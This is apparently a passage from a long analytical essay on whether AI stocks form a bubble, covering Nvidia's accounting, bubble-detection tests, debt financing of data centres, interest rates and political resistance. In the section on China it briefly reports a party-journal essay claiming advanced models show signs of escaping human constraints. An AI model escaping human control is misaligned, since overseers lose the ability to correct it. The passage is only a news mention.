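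Spreading the cost over five years is proper if the chips earn money for that long. The table also leaves out the buyers' revenue from AI, which might repay them several times over. But the chips may become obsolete sooner. If they last three years, the buyer should deduct $33 a year, and profits reported on a five-year schedule are too high. Companies disagree about how long the equipment will last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, and Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Duprey mentions a report that Microsoft had decided not to extend a cloud arrangement with Oracle that ran on older Nvidia chips, which suggests that some buyers lose interest in older chips quickly.

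Nvidia's profits also included gains on its shares in other companies. These added $7.8 billion before tax in the second quarter and $23.7 billion over six months, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit for the half-year. Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into leading AI laboratories, so a rise in the value of AI companies can raise its reported profit and lower its P/E without any increase in sales. Investors can easily correct for this because Nvidia also publishes earnings without the gains, which were $2.22 a share in the second quarter instead of $2.46. In the third quarter the gap was only two cents, so the distortion was minor by the time the shares looked cheapest.

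### Nvidia's dependence on its customers' spending

Nvidia sells equipment for building data centres, so its revenue depends on how much capacity its customers add each year, and only indirectly on how much people use AI. If AI use kept growing but the cloud companies added no more capacity this year than last, Nvidia's revenue would stop growing. If they decided they had enough capacity for now, its revenue would fall sharply, even if every existing data centre were busy.

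With the expected $130 billion in the last quarter, Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 would be about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would take it to about $740 billion the next year. Tiarsmith reports that Nvidia's management expected the five largest hyperscalers alone to have capital spending of $1.3 trillion in 2027. These figures are consistent with each other, but they mean that the forward P/E of 13 to 19 was already based on an enormous increase in other companies' spending.

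Nvidia's customers were also changing. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment that Nvidia sold in the third quarter. Smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses bought the other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. This group includes companies such as CoreWeave, which have far smaller profits than Microsoft or Alphabet and depend more on borrowing. Nvidia had also guaranteed obligations of up to $108.5 billion, and its investments in AI laboratories help to pay for its own chips, which critics call circular financing.

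By October, Nvidia had also committed to spend $390 billion with suppliers, up from $279 billion three months earlier. That is more than three years' supply at the rate it used goods in the third quarter. The commitments make sense if sales grow by 75%, and they were probably necessary to secure scarce parts. But if orders fell, Nvidia would have to pay for components it could not sell. Cisco had made similar commitments on a smaller scale, and in 2001, within about a year of its shares' peak, it wrote off more than $2 billion of surplus inventory.

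Cash flow is harder to inflate than profit, and Nvidia's fell in the second quarter even though its profit rose. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, dropped from $48.6 billion to $21.3 billion, mainly because customers owed it $22.3 billion more than three months before. They were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45. One quarter proves little, because a few large invoices sent late in July would have the same effect. But the drop weakens Loeb's point about cash, and slower payment would be one of the earliest signs that customers were becoming financially stretched. By late November US securities regulators were also investigating the company's accounting, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). The investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, but it affects how far investors could trust the profit figure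 used in the P/E.

### Statistical tests for a bubble

Since nobody can be sure what level of profits is normal, some economists have tried to detect bubbles from prices. They start by modeling a share's price as its fundamental value plus a bubble, or P = F + B. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, explain why B must grow. Investors will hold the bubble only if they expect it to earn the return they require. If $10 of a $100 share is bubble and they require 8%, B must be worth $10.80 on average a year later. If they also see a one-in-five chance that it will vanish, it must reach $13.50 if it survives, because four-fifths of $13.50 is $10.80. A surviving bubble therefore grows by more dollars each year, and usually grows faster than the fundamental value.

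Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu built the most widely used test on this idea. It estimates the equation Pₜ = μ + δPₜ₋₁ + uₜ, in which each price depends on the previous price and a random shock. In an ordinary market δ is about 1, and the price moves roughly at random. If δ is above 1, each rise tends to lead to a larger one, and economists call the price explosive. The test repeats this estimate over many overlapping periods and checks whether the highest result is too high to be chance. Central banks use it to watch for bubbles as they form.

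Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that the test often detects bubbles that don't exist when a new technology is spreading. They simulated markets with no bubble, in which dividends grew unusually fast for some years while firms adopted the technology, then grew more slowly again. As the years of fast growth approach, their discounted value rises, so prices accelerate for a while even if investors are rational. The test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% when they applied it to prices and 100% when they applied it to the ratio of prices to dividends.

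They then used data on productivity, investment in information technology and patents to try to remove the effect of technology from real prices, and tested what was left for explosive growth. For the dot-com boom, an early sign of explosive growth in May 1996 disappeared, and the explosive period shrank to December 1999 to March 2000, the last four months before the crash. They found no explosive growth in the index during the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, though some individual shares, including Tesla and Apple, still showed signs of it.

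That is the best statistical evidence against an AI bubble, but it has a weakness that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A bubble can cause companies to invest more in technology, and the adjustment then treats some of the bubble as fundamental value and removes it. Counting investment as a fundamental is especially awkward in the AI boom, where the main worry is that companies are building too many data centres. The result rules out only explosive growth beyond what the spending could explain.

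Sarkar and Wells corrected for a different flaw. Shares swing more violently at some times than at others, and the older tests can mistake a turbulent period for an explosive one. They examined twelve large technology and chip companies with daily prices. For 2022 to 2026 an older test by Phillips, Wu and Yu found explosive prices in eleven of the twelve, which is hard to believe. Their own version found them in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They dated bubbles in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron to the autumn of 2025, and all three were still under way when their data ended in 2026. In the Nasdaq Composite they found none. (Their threshold allows a false alarm about one time in ten, so among twelve companies one would expect about one by chance.)

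Their dates for Nvidia and the dot-com bubble show why an investor could not have used the test to decide when to sell. They put the start of Nvidia's bubble in November 2023 and its collapse in September 2024. Two months after the supposed collapse, the shares reached $147, and by October 2026 they cost about $237. They put the start of the dot-com bubble in April 1995, when the Nasdaq Composite stood at around 830. The index later passed 5,000, and even at the bottom of the crash in October 2002 it was above 1,100.

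Another family of models tries to predict the date of the crash. The physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues proposed that in a bubble the price follows

ln P(t) = A + B(T – t)ᵐ + C(T – t)ᵐ cos(ω ln(T – t) – φ),

where T is the most likely time for the bubble to end. The second term makes the price rise faster than exponentially as T approaches, and the third adds swings that come closer and closer together, as traders react to one another more quickly. This is the log-periodic power law. It has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price charts that have nothing to do with bubbles, and the estimated T often moves when the researcher changes the starting date. Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou used a related model in 2002 to predict that American shares would keep falling until 2004. They began a long recovery in March 2003.

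Wang and Chen recommend using the log-periodic model only alongside other evidence, such as valuations and whether investment is paying for itself. They reviewed that evidence in May 2026 and called AI a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They thought the danger was greatest in private AI laboratories, software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, but saw substantial support for the prices of the largest listed suppliers. The other two papers reached fairly similar conclusions. They found bubbles in some individual shares but not in the market as a whole, although they disagreed about which shares. All three papers were finished before October's record prices.

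### Can the biggest bubble be cheap?

Whether AI can be both cheap and the "biggest bubble of our lifetime" depends partly on how one measures a bubble's size. Measured by how far prices exceed profits, AI in 2026 was clearly smaller than the dot-com boom. Cisco traded at 200 times its profit during that boom, while in 2026 only smaller companies such as Palantir, and none of the giants, had comparable multiples.

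AI could easily be the biggest bubble in dollars even if its leading shares have P/Es in the teens or twenties, because the companies are so large that a modest overvaluation is enough. Cisco was worth about $555 billion at its peak, and Nvidia was worth about $5.7 trillion in early October 2026. If only a tenth of Nvidia's market value were excess, that excess would match Cisco's entire value. The American economy is about three times as large in dollar terms as it was in 2000, and adjusting for that raises the share to about 30%, which is still a smaller error than investors have often made about a fast-growing company.

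The "biggest" bubble can therefore have low P/Es, but Novogratz gave "cheap" as a reason to buy. If the leading companies are in a textbook bubble, their P/Es are low because of profits that won't last, so a low P/E doesn't protect a buyer. Nvidia's forward P/E was lower in November than on the day of the speech, and anyone who had bought the shares that day had lost about a fifth of their money.

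## The debt and interest rates behind AI spending

Novogratz called rising long-term borrowing costs a headwind that would not stop the rally. The largest AI spenders could afford to pay a percentage point or two more in interest, but many smaller companies could build only with borrowed money. Higher rates also reduce what investors should pay for profits many years away.

### How much the largest companies spend

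Nvidia projected that the five largest hyperscalers would have $1.3 trillion in capital spending in 2027. That would be close to double the 2026 level, since four of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) had planned about $650 billion for that year. Nvidia has an interest in high forecasts, but it also sees its customers' orders well in advance.

In its November 2026 Financial Stability Review, a twice-yearly report on dangers to the financial system, the European Central Bank (ECB) cited forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Spread over 2027 to 2030, that is about $1.4 trillion a year, barely more than Nvidia projected for 2027 alone. If the forecasters started counting earlier, the yearly average is lower. The two figures may cover slightly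 different companies, but if both are about right, spending will level off soon after 2027. That would be bad for Nvidia's shareholders, who were counting on further growth.

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for their data centres mostly with profits from their advertising, software and cloud businesses. The ECB found that in 2026 free cash flow turned negative at most of the US hyperscalers, so they had to cover the shortfall by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. Borrowing makes sense if the data centres earn more than the loans cost, so it isn't in itself a sign of distress. But the pace of building now depends on lenders as well as managers.

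### Where the borrowed money comes from

Most of the hyperscalers' borrowing has been in bonds. They issued more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements' note *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The Bank of England expected their AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Four of the companies alone had planned to spend more than twice that, so cash from their own businesses probably still covered most of the spending.

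The Federal Reserve counted more kinds of borrower and found that companies had issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This was about 31% of all the investment-grade debt (debt with a low risk of default) that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

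The companies had also made debt-like commitments that do not appear as debt in their accounts. The figures in the table overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Obligation | Who owes it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Debt in the accounts, end of 2026 (Fed forecast) | Seven large AI companies | over $800 billion |
| Leases signed but not yet started (Fed) | The same seven | over $1 trillion |
| Purchase contracts and guarantees (Fed) | The same seven | over $2 trillion |
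| All commitments outside the accounts (ECB) | Eight companies, including Anthropic | over $4 trillion |

For example, Meta set up a joint venture for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which owns 80% of the venture. The venture sold bonds to pay for the site and Meta agreed to rent it, so the bonds are the venture's debt, not Meta's. American accounting rules don't require Meta to record the lease until the site is in use (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Much of the money comes from private credit, or loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the public bond market.

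This arrangement cost Meta more than borrowing in its own name. The venture's bonds yielded 6.58%. According to IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, Meta sold its own 30-year bonds in the same month, October 2025, at 0.98 percentage points above Treasuries, which works out to a yield of roughly 5.6%. On $27 billion, the difference of about one percentage point comes to some $270 million a year. Part of that compensates lenders for the risk that Meta will one day leave, but it is still a large sum to pay for tidier accounts and more flexibility.

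The totals in the trillions exaggerate the burden somewhat. They add up future payments without discounting them, so a 15-year lease at $10 billion a year counts as $150 billion, although at 6% interest it is worth about $97 billion today. They also include guarantees that the companies may never have to honour, and contracts for electricity that they would need anyway. The ECB was more worried that, if profits disappointed, the hidden debt would gradually move into the companies' accounts and damage their credit ratings when they most needed lenders' trust.

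### Who would feel higher rates

Novogratz was right on the narrow point that higher interest rates add little to these companies' costs. One extra percentage point on $305 billion of bonds costs about $3 billion a year, which is small next to the $1.3 trillion they plan to spend. Most of their bonds also run for more than five years at a fixed rate, so a rise in yields doesn't change the interest on them.

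Interest rates matter a great deal for smaller builders. Interest on the notes for the second phase of Helios will already take more than half of the rent Galaxy is likely to collect there. The notes last five years but CoreWeave's leases last fifteen, so Galaxy will probably have to borrow again around 2031. If it had to refinance the whole $3.5 billion at a rate two percentage points higher, it would pay $70 million more a year, a quarter of the rent left after interest.

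The hyperscalers have the opposite mismatch. Meta has sold 40-year bonds and Alphabet has sold a 100-year bond, but AI chips last perhaps five years. The companies will still be repaying the debt long after they scrap the chips, and they will have to raise new money for replacements at whatever interest rates then apply.

The AI boom may also be one cause of the high rates. The Bank of England thought AI companies were borrowing so much that they could be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. If so, a longer boom makes its own financing more expensive, and investors can't assume that borrowing costs will fall while companies keep building.

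### Suppliers that finance their customers

Nvidia helps some of its customers pay for its chips. Suppose it buys $10 billion of new shares in a small cloud company, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and, at its usual margin, about $7.5 billion of gross profit, although it supplied the money itself. If the cloud company finds enough paying customers, the shares become valuable and everyone gains. If it fails, Nvidia has in effect given away chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia can easily survive that, but its shareholders could lose far more if they mistook the $10 billion for ordinary demand and expected it to recur every year.

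Chip designers and large cloud companies held more than $100 billion of investments in AI laboratories and young cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), which summarises a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. Barr said the sums are small for these suppliers but essential for the companies that receive them.

Nvidia also helps customers borrow. A lender may hesitate to accept chips as security for a $100 million loan, because nobody knows what they will sell for in three years. Nvidia can guarantee that the chips will be worth at least $40 million. If the customer defaults and the chips sell for only $15 million, Nvidia pays the other $25 million. Second-hand chips are likely to be cheap just when few companies want new ones, so Nvidia would lose sales and pay out on its guarantees in the same year. By late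 2026, Nvidia had commitments of $540 billion to suppliers and customers, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Commitments to suppliers made up $390 billion of that, leaving about $150 billion for customers.

Nvidia's financial support for its customers can't explain most of its sales. The hyperscalers bought more than half of its data-centre equipment in the third quarter, and they have plenty of money of their own. But supplier financing makes the remaining demand hard to judge, as Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, complained in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). This financing also temporarily reduces the effect of interest rates. A young company that would pay 10% to an ordinary lender pays no interest on money from a shareholder, and pays less on a loan that Nvidia has guaranteed. If Nvidia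 withdrew its support, those customers would immediately face full borrowing costs. Nvidia said in November that it would be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

### OpenAI's sales and losses

This money will earn a return only if people and businesses pay enough for AI. The companies that make the leading models give some idea of how far off that was.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second and about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss was therefore $1.09 for every dollar of sales, an improvement on about $1.50 the quarter before. But the adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) notes, and with that included the loss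 was $13.5 billion. (An operating loss is also not the same as cash spent, which may have been higher or lower.)

OpenAI's margin improved between the two quarters, but its costs rose by more than its sales. Sales grew by $3.3 billion, while costs, excluding pay in shares, grew by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. That is about $1.24 of extra cost for each extra dollar of sales. Some of that cost was presumably for training models that will bring in sales later. Still, growth was not yet narrowing the gap between costs and sales, so the company needed more outside money as it grew.

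Its rival Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the same quarter, though it counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI does not. Together the two were bringing in about $108 billion a year. If the hyperscalers spend $1.3 trillion in 2027 and everything they buy lasts ten years, which is far longer than chips last, depreciation on that year's spending alone will be $130 billion a year. That is more than the combined revenue of the two biggest model makers.

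The comparison is a little unfair to the hyperscalers, which also use the new capacity for search, advertising and their other cloud customers. It could also change quickly. If both model makers multiplied their sales by 2.6 in another year, as OpenAI had just done, they would take in about $280 billion. The ECB accepted that the hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations. The spending was a bet on a few more years of extraordinary growth, which was still continuing as of October.

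### The telecom boom of the 1990s

Even if the growth comes, the people who paid for it may not profit. In the late 1990s American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, encouraged a belief that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers had also learned to send far more data through each fibre, so the country soon had much more capacity than it could use. Prices collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Shares in Lucent, which made telecom equipment and had lent money to its customers, fell from $84 to less than $1.

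Demand eventually caught up with the networks, as Croucher points out, but many of the companies that built them were gone by then.

Suppose a company builds a cable for $100 million, borrowing $80 million of it at 10%. It expects $15 million a year in revenue and $2 million in running costs, which would leave $13 million to pay $8 million of interest. Then rivals finish their own cables and the price of capacity falls by 60%, cutting the company's revenue to $6 million. It keeps selling because revenue still exceeds running costs, and its rivals do the same, so the price stays low. But the $4 million left after running costs is only half the interest, and the company defaults. A new owner buys the cable for $30 million and earns 13% a year on it. Customers get cheap capacity, while the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose $50 million of their $80 million.

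Too much capacity was enough to cause this once the builders had fixed debts, even without a rise in interest rates. Higher rates make it happen sooner. At 14%, the same company would owe $11.2 million in interest, and a price drop of only 13% would put it in trouble.

The AI boom looks safer than the telecom boom in some ways and riskier in others. Its biggest builders have huge profits from other businesses, which the young telecom companies lacked, and in October 2026 customers still wanted more computing power than the industry could supply. Barr said that the large cloud companies had not yet passed the telecom industry's totals for investment and borrowing, but the Fed expected the pace of investment to overtake the telecom boom's fairly soon, according to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. Fibre also lasts for decades, so it could still be used when demand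 arrived, whereas a chip that sits idle for four years is nearly worthless.

In July, Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said the internet had turned out better than anyone imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble" (Pearl, 2026, *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers*).

### What a higher rate does to a share price

Higher rates also lower the value of shares directly, as the earlier example of a share paying $5 showed. The sum behind that example is the constant-growth formula,

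price = next year's cash / (r – g),

where r is the yearly return investors require and g is the rate at which the cash grows for ever. If a share will pay $3 next year, g is 6% and r is 9%, the price is $3 / 0.03, or $100. If r rises to 10%, the price is $3 / 0.04, or $75. One percentage point has removed a quarter of the value. The table repeats the sum for other growth rates.

| Growth (g) | Price at r = 9% | Price at r = 10% | Fall |
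|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $50 | $43 | 14% |
| 6% | $100 | $75 | 25% |
| 7% | $150 | $100 | 33% |
| 8% | $300 | $150 | 50% |

When interest rates rise, shares with the best growth prospects fall furthest, because more of their value comes from profits expected in the distant future. This is the main reason to doubt that AI shares can be unaffected by the bond market.

The ten-year Treasury yield had climbed about a percentage point since the start of 2026, when it was about 4.2%. This probably helps explain why the S&P 500's forward P/E fell, but expected profits grew fast enough to lift the index to a record. In the example, a company that raises next year's payment from $3 to $4 is worth $100 again at the higher rate. Novogratz's premise therefore depended on profit forecasts continuing to rise fast enough to offset the effect of higher yields on prices.

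The formula overstates the danger in some respects. No company can grow faster than the economy forever, so a more realistic calculation limits the period of fast growth. If cash grows by 20% a year for ten years and by 4% after that, raising r from 9% to 10% cuts the price by 19% instead of 25%. Also, r and g don't move independently. If yields rise because investors expect more inflation, companies may be able to charge more too, and if g rises by as much as r, the price doesn't change. In 2026, though, the ECB attributed the rise in yields to worries about government debt as well as inflation, and worries about debt don't raise a company's growth.

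The required return also has two parts, the Treasury yield and an extra return for the risk of owning shares. If investors accept a smaller extra return, share prices can hold steady when yields rise. Investors seem to have done this to some extent already. Yicai reports that the Fed judged the extra return to be near the bottom of its historical range, which left little room to absorb another rise in yields.

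The formula hardly works for the hyperscalers, because a company with negative free cash flow has no spare cash to put in the numerator. Its value comes entirely from later years, which makes it more sensitive to interest rates. If the payments in the first example started five years late, the rise from 9% to 10% would cut the price by 28%.

### Ray Dalio's opposing case

On 7 October, within about a day of Novogratz's speech, Ray Dalio told the Forbes Global CEO Conference in Singapore that AI was a "classic bubble." He said of its bursting, "I think we are close to that," according to IANS's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026). Both men thought AI was in a bubble, but they disagreed about how debt and interest rates would affect it.

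Dalio's argument starts from the difference between wealth and money. "Everybody says 'I'm worth a billion dollars' but OK, try to spend that," he said. Suppose a company has a billion shares and the last one sold for $100. The shares are worth $100 billion on paper, although perhaps only $1 billion changed hands that day. If the owners of a tenth of the shares all need cash in the same week, buyers would need $10 billion to pay $100 a share, and they may agree to buy only at a much lower price. That price then applies to all the shares, including those that weren't sold.

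A bubble can last as long as few owners need cash. Debt creates that need, because borrowers have to pay interest on fixed dates whatever the market is doing. Dalio said companies were borrowing heavily to pay for AI, and that higher interest rates could eventually burst the bubble. Higher rates increase the cash borrowers need and lower the price of what they own. Dalio also mentioned wealth taxes, which would force rich people to sell shares to pay them. Forced sales lower prices, which reduces the value of shares that other investors have pledged as collateral for loans, so those investors have to sell as well.

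Hedge funds' borrowing was already the highest since the Fed's records began in 2013, and Barr warned that it could lead to rapid sales after a sharp reversal. He was less worried about direct losses on AI loans, because debt still funded a limited part of the boom and the largest banks had plenty of capital. Novogratz had made a version of Dalio's argument in May, when he worried that three giant share offerings would use up the market's spare money.

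Eleven months earlier, Dalio had given different advice. In November 2025, Fortune quoted him as saying "Don't sell just because there's a bubble", though he warned investors to expect low returns over the next ten years. He thought AI was in a bubble that nothing had yet pricked. Novogratz would say much the same in Greenwich, and it was good advice for a time, as the S&P 500 rose by about 18% between Dalio's comments and 6 October 2026.

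Dalio's two statements are consistent, since in both he treated the need for cash as what ends a bubble. By October 2026, yields were more than a percentage point higher, companies had borrowed far more, and central banks were raising rates. His case is stronger than Novogratz's on this premise because he explained how higher borrowing costs would bring prices down, while the reports of the Greenwich speech give no reason why they would not.

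Dalio's argument is much weaker as a guide to when to sell. The hyperscalers had fixed their interest costs for years, and many of the smaller builders would not have to refinance until around 2030, so the pressure he described could take a long time to build. "Close" could mean a week or two years. Dalio has also been badly wrong about debt before. In 1982 he predicted a debt-driven depression just as one of the longest rises in American share prices was beginning, and he lost so much money that he had to let all his employees go.

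## Would rivalry with China keep AI from being slowed?

Novogratz's premise that rivalry with China would keep AI from being slowed was mostly right about AI models, since even the companies that wanted to slow down had managed only short delays. It was wrong about data centres. Texas had stopped issuing permits for them two weeks before he spoke, and in November voters in ten states turned against them. The rivalry can also lower AI companies' profits while it speeds up the technology.

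In Tiarsmith's paraphrase, Novogratz thought regulators and the industry were unlikely to slow AI "development" because both US parties see the race as existential. "Development" could mean improving models, building data centres or increasing profits, and any one of these can slow without the others. A lab can postpone a model while data centre construction continues. Models can keep improving while construction permits are delayed, because researchers learn to get more from the chips they have. Nvidia's shareholders depend most on construction, while shareholders in an AI company depend on its profits.

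### What the two governments said

President Donald Trump's remarks are the best evidence for the premise. When reporters asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces".

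By early November Trump sounded more flexible. He told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later he addressed a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, and news reports differ on one word of what he said. Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust".

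If he said "robust", he was ruling out strict rules of any kind. If he said "globalist", he was mainly rejecting international rules, which would fit his audience and leave room for American ones. In both versions he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so he was not promising tough domestic regulation. His statements make a federal slowdown unlikely while he is president, unless China slows down too.

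China was giving some signs that it might accept limits on AI. At the same summit, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's economic planning agency had said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

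None of this amounts to a slowdown yet. Countries can adopt safety standards and still develop AI very fast, and China, whose best models are some months behind, has an obvious interest in persuading the United States to wait. But the American argument against slowing down assumes that China would race ahead, and in November that was less certain than Novogratz's premise implied.

### Companies that tried to slow themselves

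Three weeks before the Greenwich conference, the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman), SpaceX (Elon Musk) and Google's AI division (Demis Hassabis) said they supported a coordinated AI slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI researchers signed a statement in favour, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). The White House responded by defending minimal regulation.

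Without coordination, labs may race even when they would all be better off slowing down together. Suppose two labs would each gain 12 if both slowed down and 10 if both raced, because racing leads to damaging accidents. If only one races, it gains 15 and the other gains 5. Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does (15 instead of 12, or 10 instead of 5), so both race and each gains 10 instead of 12. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An enforced agreement could get both labs to slow down, but an American agreement would not bind a Chinese lab. This is probably the best argument for Novogratz's premise, and it applies even if everyone in the industry sincerely wants to slow down.

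The steps companies took on their own were modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Smaller experiments continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This pause has no fixed end, so it could cost Anthropic more in sales than the training delay.

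Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed the same day that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only as safeguards improve. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that labs could easily game that measure. Such an agreement would address the prisoner's dilemma directly, but by early December the labs had not agreed on what to measure.

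Reuters reported on 28 September, eight days before the speech, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in safety tests. So Novogratz could have known that a leading lab would give up sales for safety. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Delays this short barely affect demand for chips, because a lab can use its chips to serve customers in the meantime.

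### The revolt against data centres

The greatest resistance came from state and local politicians, including Republicans. In November 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state "the epicenter of AI development". In August 2026 he paused approvals for data centres to connect to the power grid. Trump called the state's opposition a "mistake" (Goldenstein, 2026, *Trump calls Texas' data center opposition a "mistake"*). But on 21 September Abbott went further and told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data-centre permits until developers had completed audits of their power and water use.

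Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, still beat him in November after campaigning for a stricter moratorium. She promised to block all new permits until the legislature passed laws on water, electricity and local consent (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). The session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. Texas legislators ordinarily meet every other year, so if they fail to agree, the pause could last until 2029 unless the governor calls a special session.

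Voters elsewhere were at least as hostile. They sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a large site, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. In a national exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. People can object to a building next door without wanting AI to slow down, so the figure is weak evidence of their views on the race. But Stanciuc also mentions earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the race, so even if politicians in both parties see it as existential, they need votes from people who disagree.

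Analysts tried to estimate how much construction was in danger.

| Who estimated | What they estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Share of planned US capacity in states likely to restrict data centres | about 45% |
| UBS | Share of US capacity due in 2028 that construction pauses could put at risk | around 30% |
| Dan Ives, technology analyst | Share of 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centres that will be cancelled | at least 10% |

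Goldman's figure, reported by Stanciuc, is the largest because it counts every planned site in those states, including those that will go ahead. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives UBS's estimate and describes how investors' fear of slower construction brought AI shares down two days after the election. Of the three, only Ives, who is usually bullish, predicted cancellations. He also thought that up to 20% of the projects could face a much longer approval process (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026).

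Ives still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but he now thought growth in their spending would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Since Nvidia's sales follow that spending, an earlier peak is bad for its shareholders even if nobody cancels existing projects.

A delay alone costs a rich company fairly little. If investors require a 9% return, a profit that arrives a year late is worth about 8% less. A company that builds with borrowed money has a bigger problem. If it owes $1 billion at 10%, it pays $100 million in interest for each year it waits for a permit, with no rent coming in.

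The revolt may achieve less than its supporters hope. Hinojosa's moratorium would apply to new permits, and the industry's trade group says its members will keep building (The Dispute Index, *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals*, 2026). Trump has offered to work with states that want the projects. Hill County, apparently the first Texas county to pass a moratorium, withdrew it after a lawsuit and gave developers a checklist of requirements instead (Goldenstein, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, 2026). But a state has much more legal power than a county, and Abbott's order shows how quickly a governor can use it.

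Builders could also go abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day after the election that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was considering other countries. Moving abroad would keep AI growing but would not help the owners of unfinished sites in Texas.

Novogratz's own company, Galaxy, is one of those owners. Bickerton cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that put it among the data-centre developers most exposed to Texas. A freeze on permits might make Helios more valuable, but it would hurt Galaxy's other planned sites in the state. Novogratz almost certainly knew about Abbott's order when he spoke in Greenwich. If he was thinking only of national regulation, his premise is much more plausible, but it leaves out state politics, which threatened his listeners' shares most.

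### How a race can hurt shareholders

Even if politicians stopped obstructing construction, a race could still hurt the companies in it. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, described AI spending as an arms race in Fortune's *Jefferies' Chris Wood called Japan's crash and the U.S. housing bubble* (2025). The big technology companies used to dominate separate markets and needed relatively little equipment. Now they are all buying expensive equipment to compete in the same market. Wood thought they were doing it partly because "they're terrified of being disrupted". A company that invests out of fear may keep spending even when it expects a poor return, because it expects to do worse if it stops.

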